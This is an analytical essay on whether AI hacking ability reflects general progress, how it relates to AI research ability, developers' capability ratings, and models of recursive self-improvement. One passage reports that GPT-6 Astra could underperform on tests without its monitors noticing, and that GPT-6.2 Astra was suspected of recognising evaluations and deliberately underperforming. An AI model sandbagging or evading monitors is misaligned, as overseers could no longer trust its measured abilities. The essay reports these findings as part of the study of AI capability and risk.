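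Hard hacking tasks were therefore nearly useless for training until models could occasionally solve them. Models need general ability to get their first successes, after which practice can raise the success rate quickly. Opus 4.6 produced two Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts, which is about the success rate at which practice starts to become possible. There is no evidence that Anthropic trained on that task, but one would expect a skill to rise suddenly if general progress first made practice worthwhile and a developer then provided it. In that case, general ability and specialised training would each explain part of the rise.

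Tasks are plentiful, because open-source projects publish their code along with a record of past flaws and repairs. Epoch AI describes two benchmarks built from such records, CyberGym with 1,507 historical flaws and ExploitGym with 898. CyberGym counts a crash only if the same input does not crash the repaired program, so each published repair serves as a second automatic check. Both benchmarks are tests, but any environment that can score a model can also be used to train it, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Crowcroft told Live Science that OpenAI claimed its models were "being trained in the ExploitGym" when they broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI was running the benchmark as a test.

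Failed hacking attempts are cheap and easy to repeat. Carlini and colleagues ran each search in a container, a sealed-off copy of the program and the software it needs. If the model breaks one copy, the testers can start another. Their thousand searches of OpenBSD cost under $20 each on average. By contrast, a chemist whose experiment fails needs fresh materials and perhaps another week.

Feedback is also fast, at least for short tasks, because it is immediately clear whether a program has crashed. It is slower for long attacks. At GPT-6 Astra's pace, a developer training a model on Zero Energy would wait almost two days to learn whether one attempt had worked, unless the range awarded points along the way.

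Zhuo and colleagues still expect hacking to be harder to teach than many other skills. Records of complex attacks on real organisations are scarce, partly because releasing them raises ethical problems. Specialists need a lot of time to label security data accurately. Most models haven't learned to use security specialists' tools, so they fall back on ordinary search and command-line programs. Attackers also keep changing their methods, so a model may face situations unlike any in its training.

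Hacking shares these advantages with other kinds of work. Ordinary programming also has reliable tests, plentiful code, quick results and software that is easy to copy. So does mathematics, when proof-checking software can verify the answer. A developer that trained a model heavily on checkable computer work, without focusing on security, might well produce one that is good at hacking. The skill would then be a by-product, as Anthropic claims, but of progress in one large family of tasks and not necessarily in everything.

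### What developers have trained on

Zhuo and colleagues say hacking systems develop in three stages. Models first learn facts about security from text. Engineers then write a fixed workflow around a model and connect it to hacking tools. Finally, developers train the model itself in security environments. Zhuo's team expected models to discover zero-days in this last stage, which they called "underexplored" in February 2026.

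Two months later, Mythos Preview was finding zero-days with a simple scaffold and, according to Anthropic, no explicit training. Perhaps the third stage is unnecessary for a model that codes well enough. Zhuo and colleagues themselves give a reason to think so when they argue that removing exploits from a model's training data doesn't remove the danger, because many attacks come from reasoning about a system rather than from remembered examples. Alternatively, companies may have been further ahead than published research suggested.

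Specialised training has helped in academic studies. Zhuo and colleagues cite VulnLLM-R, a model specialised for finding flaws, which outperformed general reasoning models. They also cite a study by Zhuo and others in which training on artificial records of hacking sessions improved results on several sets of capture-the-flag puzzles.

The clearest statement from a company came the day after the date on their preprint. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes that model as the first that the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". If this training had produced a narrow specialist, the model's hacking score should have risen much more than its other scores. OpenAI published results for it and its predecessors:

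| Benchmark | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | 67.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 62.2% | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer) | 37.9% | 38.2% | 64.7% |
| SWE-Lancer IC Diamond (freelance programming) | 74.6% | 76.0% | 81.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 55.6% | 56.4% | 56.8% |
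| GDPval (professional tasks in 44 occupations) | 70.9% | no score | 70.9% |

The new model failed 31% fewer capture-the-flag hacking puzzles than GPT-5.2-Codex, 37% fewer command-line tasks and 43% fewer desktop tasks. Because hacking improved no more than the other skills, general progress in operating a computer could account for the whole hacking gain. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI trained the model to find security flaws, while solving the puzzles mostly requires exploiting them.

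The last row counts against the view that all of this is general ability. GPT-5.3-Codex only equalled GPT-5.2 on GDPval, which covers work such as writing documents and preparing presentations. Most of the skills that improved involve operating a computer, though not all such skills improved much, since the SWE-Bench Pro score barely changed.

OpenAI's announcement also weakens the argument based on GPT-5.5. By the time that model matched Mythos Preview on the institute's puzzles, OpenAI had been training at least one model directly on flaws. It may have used the same exercises for GPT-5.5. If so, the two companies could have reached similar scores in different ways.

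A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview did better than an earlier one on both of the UK institute's ranges, and the institute remarks that notable jumps don't always require a new model. Checkpoints of the same model normally have the same size, so additional training probably caused the improvement. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether that training included hacking.

### Where the abilities come apart

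Models that are strong in general but poor at hacking would be evidence that hacking skill comes from specialised training. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro seem to be two such models. Epoch AI lists both at 0% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of whole attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview.

Timing explains part of the gap for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, about five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The UK institute estimated that time horizons for hacking were doubling about every five months. Meta released Muse Spark in the same week as Mythos Preview, so timing can't explain its score.

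Refusals might explain some low hacking scores, because a model that declines to attack gets the same score as one that tries and fails. Epoch AI's list doesn't include refusal rates, and companies often test for dangerous abilities with some safeguards off, so refusals may not have affected the results on that list. They can distort other comparisons, though. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model, and it designed the Fable versions with safeguards that block or limit their performance in areas such as hacking. A low hacking score for a Fable model may therefore reflect those safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

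CyScenarioBench counts only complete attacks, so a model that finished nine-tenths of every attack would also score 0%. Models from different companies may also have been tested on different tasks. Irregular has vouched for comparisons between companies, but according to a note in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, each company's scores come from "unique tasks". Both could be true if Irregular gives each company different tasks of equal difficulty. Otherwise, comparisons between companies are less reliable, including the one that shows a rise from Mythos 5 to GPT-6 Astra.

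The two zeros are weak evidence of a separate hacking skill because they have so many possible explanations. Mythos Preview was probably also stronger than both models overall, and a modest general advantage can raise a score from 0% to 29% on a test that counts only complete successes.

Claude Opus 4.7 is a better case, because Anthropic tried to separate hacking skill from general ability. ITPro quotes the company as saying that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking capabilities. According to Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the resulting model was ahead of Opus 4.6 in general but similar to it at hacking. General ability can evidently rise without measured hacking skill rising too.

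However, Anthropic would have had little reason to suppress the skill unless it expected hacking to improve along with everything else, as the by-product explanation predicts. The training may also have left the model able to hack but reluctant to do so. Zhuo and colleagues note that a little further training can undo a model's safety training. If further training quickly restored Opus 4.7's hacking, the skill would have been there all along.

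GPT-6 Astra shows a milder mismatch. It reached Critical, OpenAI's highest level for hacking, but scored lower than Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, which has about 2,500 PhD-level questions across many subjects. In OpenAI's own launch table, Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Fable scored 65.0%.

This comparison doesn't show that hacking skill has diverged from general ability. Critical is an absolute level that OpenAI assigns only to its own models, so a Claude model can't receive it however well it hacks. Evidence of a divergence would be a clearly lower hacking score than Astra's for the model behind Fable 5.1, tested with its safeguards off. The ranking of strong models also varies from test to test, and a gap of eight points on one exam is ordinary. When Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with Fable 5 on 13 benchmarks, Opus 5 scored higher on eight, according to SiliconANGLE's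 *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026).

Astra also improved on at least one test that has nothing to do with security. The ARC-AGI tests present unfamiliar problems that a model must teach itself to solve. Live Science reports that the best model scored 30.2% on 24 July, when humans generally scored close to 100%. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had reached 62.7% by early September under the organisers' standard conditions. Training in hacking is unlikely to explain that improvement. But a computer scores these problems too, so broad training on checkable tasks could explain the result as well as general ability could.

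Anil Seth told Live Science that today's systems are very good at things like coding and mathematical proofs but "really not so good" at common-sense reasoning. In his view, the main division in AI's abilities is between coding and mathematics on one side and common sense and real-world action on the other. Hacking belongs with coding, and the evidence as a whole suggests that the skill grew mainly out of general progress in computer work, with some direct training on top, at least at OpenAI. A leap in hacking should therefore raise expectations considerably for programming and formal mathematics, but much less for work that only people can judge.

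### Chess, Go and protein folding

Computers have surpassed people at difficult intellectual work before. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments that can take months. None of these successes led to a takeoff, so a sceptic can argue that superhuman hacking won't either.

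In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. They were reasoning from people, who use the same memory, planning and judgment for chess as for everything else. Deep Blue won largely by searching about 200 million positions a second. People could make the same mistake about hacking. The UK institute's expert-level tasks typically require a person with more than ten years' experience, who will have learned many other things in that time, but a model that can do the tasks may not have.

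The usual reply is that the earlier systems each served a single purpose. Deep Blue ran on chips that IBM designed for chess. AlphaGo could only choose Go moves. A later DeepMind program, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by one method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so learning one game did not improve play at the others. AlphaFold predicted molecular structures and could not write code. By contrast, the model that breaks into a simulated company can also write software, answer chemistry questions and run experiments on other AI models, all with the same trained parameters.

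This reply shows that the Deep Blue analogy fails as a forecast. Deep Blue could not have started a takeoff under any theory of how takeoffs happen, because it could not help develop its successor. Since its failure to start one was certain in advance, that failure is not evidence about a system that can do such work.

The reply doesn't show that hacking skill will carry over to anything else, though. People can ask a general-purpose model to do almost any task, but getting better at one task doesn't necessarily make it better at the rest. GPT-5.3-Codex, a general-purpose model, improved greatly at operating a desktop computer while its score on professional tasks did not change.

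The older successes are more useful as a guide to which skills machines acquire first. A computer can tell who has won a game of chess or Go, so AlphaGo and AlphaZero could improve by playing themselves millions of times. DeepMind could check AlphaFold's predictions against a large public archive of protein structures that laboratories had already worked out. In all these fields developers had an easy and reliable way to measure success, and they have one for much of hacking too. On that pattern, AI was likely to become exceptionally good at hacking fairly early, whether or not a takeoff was near.

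## How far hacking skill carries over to AI research

A computer can check some parts of AI research, such as whether a program runs or whether a change makes training faster. If all of the work could be checked this way, a model that hacks well would probably make a good AI researcher. Whether it actually would therefore depends on how much of the work resembles hacking and how well the model does the rest.

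### The two jobs compared

Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the idea, building the code and data, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses these phases to classify the work the company's researchers give to AI agents. Hackers do most of these things too, but often under easier conditions.

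| Part of the work | Hacking | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Someone usually sets the goal, and the hacker chooses the route | The researcher often has to choose the goal as well |
| Writing code | Tools and exploits | Training code, tests and infrastructure |
| Running experiments | Quick trials on a system that mostly behaves the same way each time | Training runs whose results vary by chance |
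| Judging results | The attack works or it doesn't | A small gain may be luck, or may vanish in a larger model |
| Time to feedback | Seconds to days | Hours to months |
| Computing power | Enough to run the model | Enough to run the model and to train others |

Hacking and AI research overlap most in code. A hacker reads a large, unfamiliar program to find how it can go wrong, and an AI researcher does much the same when a training run fails. Models can also carry out very large software projects. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to write a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model directed more than 1,000 helper agents for eight days, and the result boots on a laptop. Coding ability is unlikely to limit such a model as a researcher.

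Hacking involves some choice about which questions to pursue. When OpenAI's experts had GPT-6 Astra attack a hardened browser, the company barred them from giving the model ideas or steering its research, so the model had to decide for itself what to try next. OpenAI notes that people usually do both when they look for flaws with an AI agent. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack and another 12 to adapt it to the official release, which had some protections that the version it first attacked lacked. But OpenAI had chosen the browser and defined success. A researcher has to decide which of many goals deserves the next month of work, and a bad choice may not become obvious until the month is over.

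Hacking and AI research differ most in how people judge results. If an exploit works, the hacker is done. A researcher who changes a training method has to tell a real gain from luck, because the same model trained twice from different random starting points gets slightly different scores. Suppose those scores have a standard deviation of one point, and a new idea raises the average by one point. To make the gain twice its standard error, the researcher needs eight training runs with the idea and eight without it, since √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.5. If each run takes five hours on one chip, confirming the improvement takes 80 hours of chip time.

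Trying things until one passes a check works well in hacking, but it can mislead researchers. A researcher who tests 20 useless ideas, each with a 5% chance of looking good by luck, has a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to work (1 − 0.95^20).

Hacking also requires little besides the model. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. Those tokens cost less than a night in many hotels. AI research also requires chips for training models. OpenAI says computing power limits its progress and may matter more as other obstacles shrink. A model's hacking record doesn't show how well it would choose which experiments to run on scarce chips.

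### Signs that the skill carries over

The best evidence from hacking itself that the skill carries over to AI research is that AISI saw the two Astra models experiment as they solved Zero Energy. Mathur adds that the models adapted to unfamiliar problems. A researcher needs the same habits of guessing how a system works, finding a test that could prove the guess wrong, and using the result to improve the guess.

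These habits probably extend beyond hacking. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also set a record on the Vals Science Index, which includes running experiments to work out how a simulated system behaves. But simulations and computer networks both respond quickly, so neither success at hacking nor this record shows that a model can plan experiments well when each one takes a week and produces noisy data.

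OpenAI's announcement of 6 September 2026 is more relevant because it is about AI research itself. The company said it now had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

Much of the evidence in the announcement is about how much OpenAI's researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher by usage was spending more than $600 a day on agents, at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An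 agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach still adds a workday to the total.

Some of the other signs are harder to dismiss. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers who run experiments are also running more of them than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but its computing power grew over the same period, so the increase isn't entirely due to the agents.

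Agents have taken on much less of the planning. OpenAI says high-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the text they produce. That share could be small even if agents planned well, since a decision takes fewer words than a program and researchers may prefer to make decisions themselves. But the company also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The intern therefore mostly does the parts of research that have a close counterpart in hacking.

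In October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Sam Altman set a September 2026 deadline for OpenAI to build an AI research intern. OpenAI announced the intern on schedule, five days after it gave Astra a Critical rating for hacking. Hacking ability, however, had exceeded AISI's forecasts. If hacking skill carried over fully to research, one might expect research ability to have arrived early too. This suggests that the two advances were not a single leap, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI both defined the intern and decided that it had built one.

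### Two ratings for the same model

Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks dangerous abilities and rates cybersecurity and AI self-improvement separately. A model reaches High if its ability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. The ratings for GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the ratings for the two newest models.

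| Model | Released in 2026 | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Critical | High |

GPT-6 Astra had the top rating for hacking but didn't reach even High for self-improvement. The levels describe harm and don't put hacking and research on a common scale, so the ratings can't be used to measure the gap between the two skills. Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches High for self-improvement when it helps as much, relative to a 2024 baseline, as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. If OpenAI had chosen a junior engineer as the standard, Astra might have qualified. Because the standard is a mid-career engineer, the company could announce an intern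 three days after releasing a model that it rated below High.

GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra make a fairer comparison, because OpenAI released them together in November. Both are rated Critical for hacking, and OpenAI reports that they score within half a point of each other on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark. Yet only Astra was rated High for self-improvement, so their hacking ratings and coding scores were not enough to tell which model would cross that threshold. The difference in research ability may still be small, since Astra could be just above the threshold and Sol just below it.

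OpenAI's flagship reached Critical for hacking in September, and its successor reached High for self-improvement in November. Hacking skill improved less over the same period. Irregular found no improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz reads the full set of tests as a moderate gain. One would expect this pattern if hacking ability were a leading indicator of research ability. But it is a single case, and the two-month delay depends on where OpenAI set two unrelated thresholds.

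The tests behind the self-improvement rating show what it covers. OpenAI uses five:

- **Research debugging.** The model looks for the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of 41, which was below the company's guide level for High.
- **Chip programming.** The model writes small programs for OpenAI's own chips and tries to make them run faster than a reference version while still computing the right answer.
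- **NanoGPT.** The model gets one Nvidia H100, a chip for training AI, and tries to shorten the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard. The score is (old time − new time) / old time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means training about 3.6 times as fast.
- **PostTrainBench Lite.** The model has five hours and one H100 to improve a small language model by training it further. It scores 0 for no improvement and 1 for matching a version that has already had such training.
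- **MLE-Bench Revised.** The model tackles 72 machine-learning problems, most of them from public competitions, and OpenAI ranks its solutions against a set of strong ones.

In each of these tests, someone else has chosen the problem and the answer can be definitively scored. The tests measure the parts of AI research that most resemble hacking. A model could score well on all five and still be poor at choosing a question or interpreting an ambiguous result. OpenAI cautions that the NanoGPT test is small, and that doing well on it does not show that a model can plan and operate full-scale training runs.

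Mowshowitz calls GPT-6.2 Astra's NanoGPT score a "huge jump" and sees it as a sign of how quickly models go from slightly to very helpful once they are good enough at a task. If he is right, a below-High rating may soon be out of date.

Anthropic judges its models partly by how much they speed up its research as a whole. A model that writes code instantly would speed up that research only a little if researchers still had to wait for chips. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, the company found no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI. Its November card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again did not treat the models as having crossed its threshold for AI research.

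In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz disputes the November decision. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. That estimate is for a different model that Anthropic was using internally, but Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close in ability. Since the central estimate is just under a factor of 2 and the upper figure is well over it, Anthropic's conclusion could be correct, but the estimate gives the company little reason to be confident in it.

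Anthropic's hacking results could not have settled that dispute. Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more known flaws than Opus 5.5 on one of the company's internal tests. But Mediasat reports that, according to a footnote, the two were roughly on par in the company's other evaluations. Those scores alone give little indication of whether the newer model had changed the pace of research.

### Models that do research

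Direct studies of AI agents at work avoid some of these problems. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how researchers' tasks turned out and how often a person stepped in. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours.

Compared with these figures, Astra's 29 unassisted hours on the browser make AI look far more independent at hacking than at research. The difference is partly due to the rules. OpenAI had forbidden its experts to help with the browser, while its researchers were free to step in and may often have done so just to save time. The figures for research tasks also end before Astra's release. However, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those probably require the most judgment, so AI may be worse at research than the success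 rates suggest.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole research projects. They took research questions from two unpublished papers, so that the agents could not have memorised the answers, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering and were able to build and run the experiments, but the original papers' authors rejected both of the agents' papers for other reasons. When the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

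Two rejections are limited evidence. Leading machine-learning conferences reject about three-quarters of submissions, and at that rate two human papers would both be rejected 56% of the time. The original authors may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The study does show that the engineering can succeed while the research fails, and nearly every hacking test measures something closer to the engineering.

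An August 2026 study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had a much better outcome. Automated researchers worked on ten alignment failures, cases in which a model behaves in ways its developers do not want, and mitigated all ten. This is real and useful AI research, but the agents had a known fault to correct, which makes the work more like finding and repairing a software flaw than writing a paper on an open question. The fixed target is the most obvious explanation for the better outcome, though the two studies used different tasks and standards, so comparing them can't confirm it.

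SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, has agents rebuild AI models for biology from the papers that describe them. Here too the goal is fixed, because each paper states what the finished model should achieve. Across six tasks, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained not to refuse requests reached 83% of the published performance, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69%. The gain is substantial, but much smaller than the jump from no successes to a perfect record on Zero Energy.

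Mythos 5.2 was also better at carrying out work than at judging it when Anthropic had teams of scientists use it on difficult research scenarios. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But according to the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, the model invoked papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Anthropic judged it highly capable at reviewing literature and running computations but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". The scenarios were not about AI research, but AI researchers also need to tell new ideas from old ones.

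Anthropic's broadest measure is an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models as raters, and they may overrate work by models like themselves. But a constant bias would inflate both figures, so it could not easily explain such a large rise. The index doesn't show how much Claude speeds up research overall, because the remaining 74% of the work might also go faster with Claude's help, or it might hold everything else up.

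These measures agree more than they first appear to. Agents do well when someone has defined the problem and can check the answer, and they have taken over a growing share of that work. They are worse at judging whether a result is new, sound or worth having. Hacking skill carries over mainly to the well-defined, checkable work. That may be enough to speed up research considerably, as METR's estimate suggests, but people still have to make many of the decisions the research depends on.

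### Late ratings and interested raters

Someone who expects a takeoff soon could reply that the ratings understate what models can do. A company tests a particular version with particular tools, and OpenAI acknowledges that its results are a lower bound. By the time a company publishes a system card, its researchers may already be using a stronger model. METR's estimate for Anthropic was for a model of this kind.

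A model might also do badly on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could underperform on tests without getting caught. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it is being tested, and Mowshowitz suspects that it deliberately underperformed in some biology evaluations, though he doesn't offer evidence that it did so on the research tests. If a model did underperform on those but not on hacking, its hacking scores would suggest that its research rating was too low.

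The companies also have money at stake. Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs stronger safeguards before release, which gives the company a reason to rate it lower. But a company also has a reason to rate its models higher, because it looks more valuable to investors if it claims to be close to automating research. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking even though this delayed parts of its development and release, and two months later it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement. These decisions make it less likely that OpenAI simply avoids inconvenient ratings. It is easier to suspect Anthropic of doing so with Mythos 5.2, because an outside estimate came so close to a doubling.

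Outside scrutiny has increased, but much of it does not measure how much AI speeds up research. For example, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes letting four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, work on the company's premises to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

The objection has some force, but it is a reason to improve measurements of research ability rather than rely more on hacking scores. A research rating that is two months late still measures the relevant skill. Hacking scores can also be late or too low, and using them to estimate research ability depends on an uncertain comparison between the two jobs.

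### What a hacking result still adds

Once someone has measured a model's research ability directly, a hacking result can add information only where that measurement is wrong or incomplete. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed some level of research ability, and that strong hacking is twice as likely in a model that has crossed it. Without that measurement or any other evidence, learning that the model hacks well raises the probability to 67%.

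Suppose a direct test of research ability is right 90% of the time, whether or not the model has crossed the level. A pass raises the probability that it has to 90%, and strong hacking then raises it only to 95%. After a failed test the probability is 10%, and strong hacking raises it to 18%. These figures assume that the two tests' errors are unrelated. Some of the errors probably overlap, because both tests favour work with a checkable answer, and in that case the hacking result adds even less.

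Hacking results are more useful for models that nobody has tested on research. Open-weight models may come with no rating for self-improvement, but AISI can test them on its ranges as soon as they are released. AISI is also independent of the developers, so its results are a useful check when a company reports very strong hacking but an unexpectedly low research rating. The right response would be to retest the model's research ability.

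For the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, there is now better evidence of AI research ability than hacking results. In December 2026, the behaviour AISI saw in Zero Energy still added some evidence, because it showed models experimenting their way through a problem with no known solution. Their success in breaking in added much less, because OpenAI had already rated one of the two models High for self-improvement and METR had already estimated the effect of AI on Anthropic's research.

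## Whether AI research done by AI would speed itself up

METR estimates that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast in November 2026. That could be a one-time gain, after which AI progress would continue at about twice its old speed. In a takeoff, faster research would produce better models, which would speed up research again by enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find.

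People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Two METR researchers write in a 2026 note that Musk and others apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research. Some people reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that needs no human help. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says that AI building AI has already sped up progress. That is recursive self-improvement in the loosest sense, but it doesn't show whether progress will keep getting faster.

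### A model of the loop

Economists often model research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−b) × L^m

A is the quality of AI software. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. If the power needed halves, A doubles. By one such measure, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. L is the amount of research effort, and c is a constant.

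The exponent m measures the returns to effort. If m is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If they duplicate one another's work, m is lower. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If b is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks.

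In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, a fixed research effort has produced slower and slower growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar findings for AI software. Companies have kept progress going by hiring more people and buying more chips.

AI researchers could change this because better software increases their number. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways in which this happens. More capable models can do a larger share of research tasks, while more efficient models do more research with the same chips, much as if the population of researchers had grown. Suppose that AI does all the research and that L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of the software is then:

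(dA/dt) / A = c × A^(m−b)

This rises with A only if m is greater than b, that is, if r = m/b is greater than 1. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, even though AI does all the work. The table shows how long successive doublings take when b = 1 and the first takes 12 months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 |
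| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| 1.9 | 12 months | 6.4 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

The doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years with r = 1.2, and into a little over two years with r = 1.9. Something would stop the process before then, but the equation can't be used to predict what or when.

An r below 1 would not rule out a large burst of progress. Suppose automation suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, with r = 0.7 and b = 1. Progress would become five times as fast (10^0.7), so the next doubling would take 2.4 months instead of 12. Each later doubling would take 23% longer than the last, but doublings wouldn't take a year again until the software was about 200 times as good. People living through this would probably call it a takeoff, even though the burst would eventually fade.

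The jump in effort could be much bigger than tenfold. In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. Such companies now employ thousands. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, co-wrote the paper with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, among others. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

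### What could slow the loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, two of Chan's other co-authors, wrote a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought on whether AI could cause an intelligence explosion by improving software, without more or better chips. Most of the debate since then has been about factors that the simple equation leaves out.

Computing power for experiments could limit the speedup. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs and 90% on experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Suppose, for illustration, that research effort depends equally on researchers and computing power, so that doubling the researchers alone raises effort by 41% (a factor of √2). With a fixed stock of chips, r would then fall by half,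 for example from 1.2 to 0.6.

The usual reply is that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments, but this helps only if small experiments remain useful as the largest models grow. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they have to. Small experiments can be a poor guide to what works at full scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI researchers might find better ways to do it.

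The best algorithms may depend on large computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Software progress might therefore stall if companies stopped building bigger computers. But Cunningham and colleagues, who cite this estimate, suggest that companies looked for ideas that work at large scale because they were buying more computing power every year. The companies might have found different ideas if their computers had stayed the same size.

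Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. Suppose AI does 80% of the work on a project 100 times as fast as before, while people do the other 20% at their old speed. The project now takes 20.8% of the original time, so it is only about 4.8 times as fast. Even if the AI's share took no time at all, the project would be only 5 times as fast.

The obvious candidate for the remaining 20% is judgment about what to try, but AI seems to be improving at this too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The comparison tested choosing the next step in a project, which is easier than choosing the project, and Anthropic was testing its own model. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that judgment will delay automation indefinitely.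 Davidson and others have also shown, in a model that includes both software and hardware research, that fast enough automation could cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

AI may also help with only one part of the software. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement in the same process raises the total only to 1.98, and no further work on it can raise the total past 2. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to contribute unevenly like this, so they expect "growth spurts" that fade when AI runs out of room to improve the parts it is good at.

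Training runs also take time, currently three months or more for some models. In the example with r = 1.2, this would not matter for years, because each of the first ten doublings would take longer than three months. Those ten doublings would make the software about 1,000 times as good. With r = 1.9, the fourth doubling would take less than three months. Developers can partly avoid this limit by training an existing model further instead of starting again, and more efficient training shortens the runs. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much either method can help.

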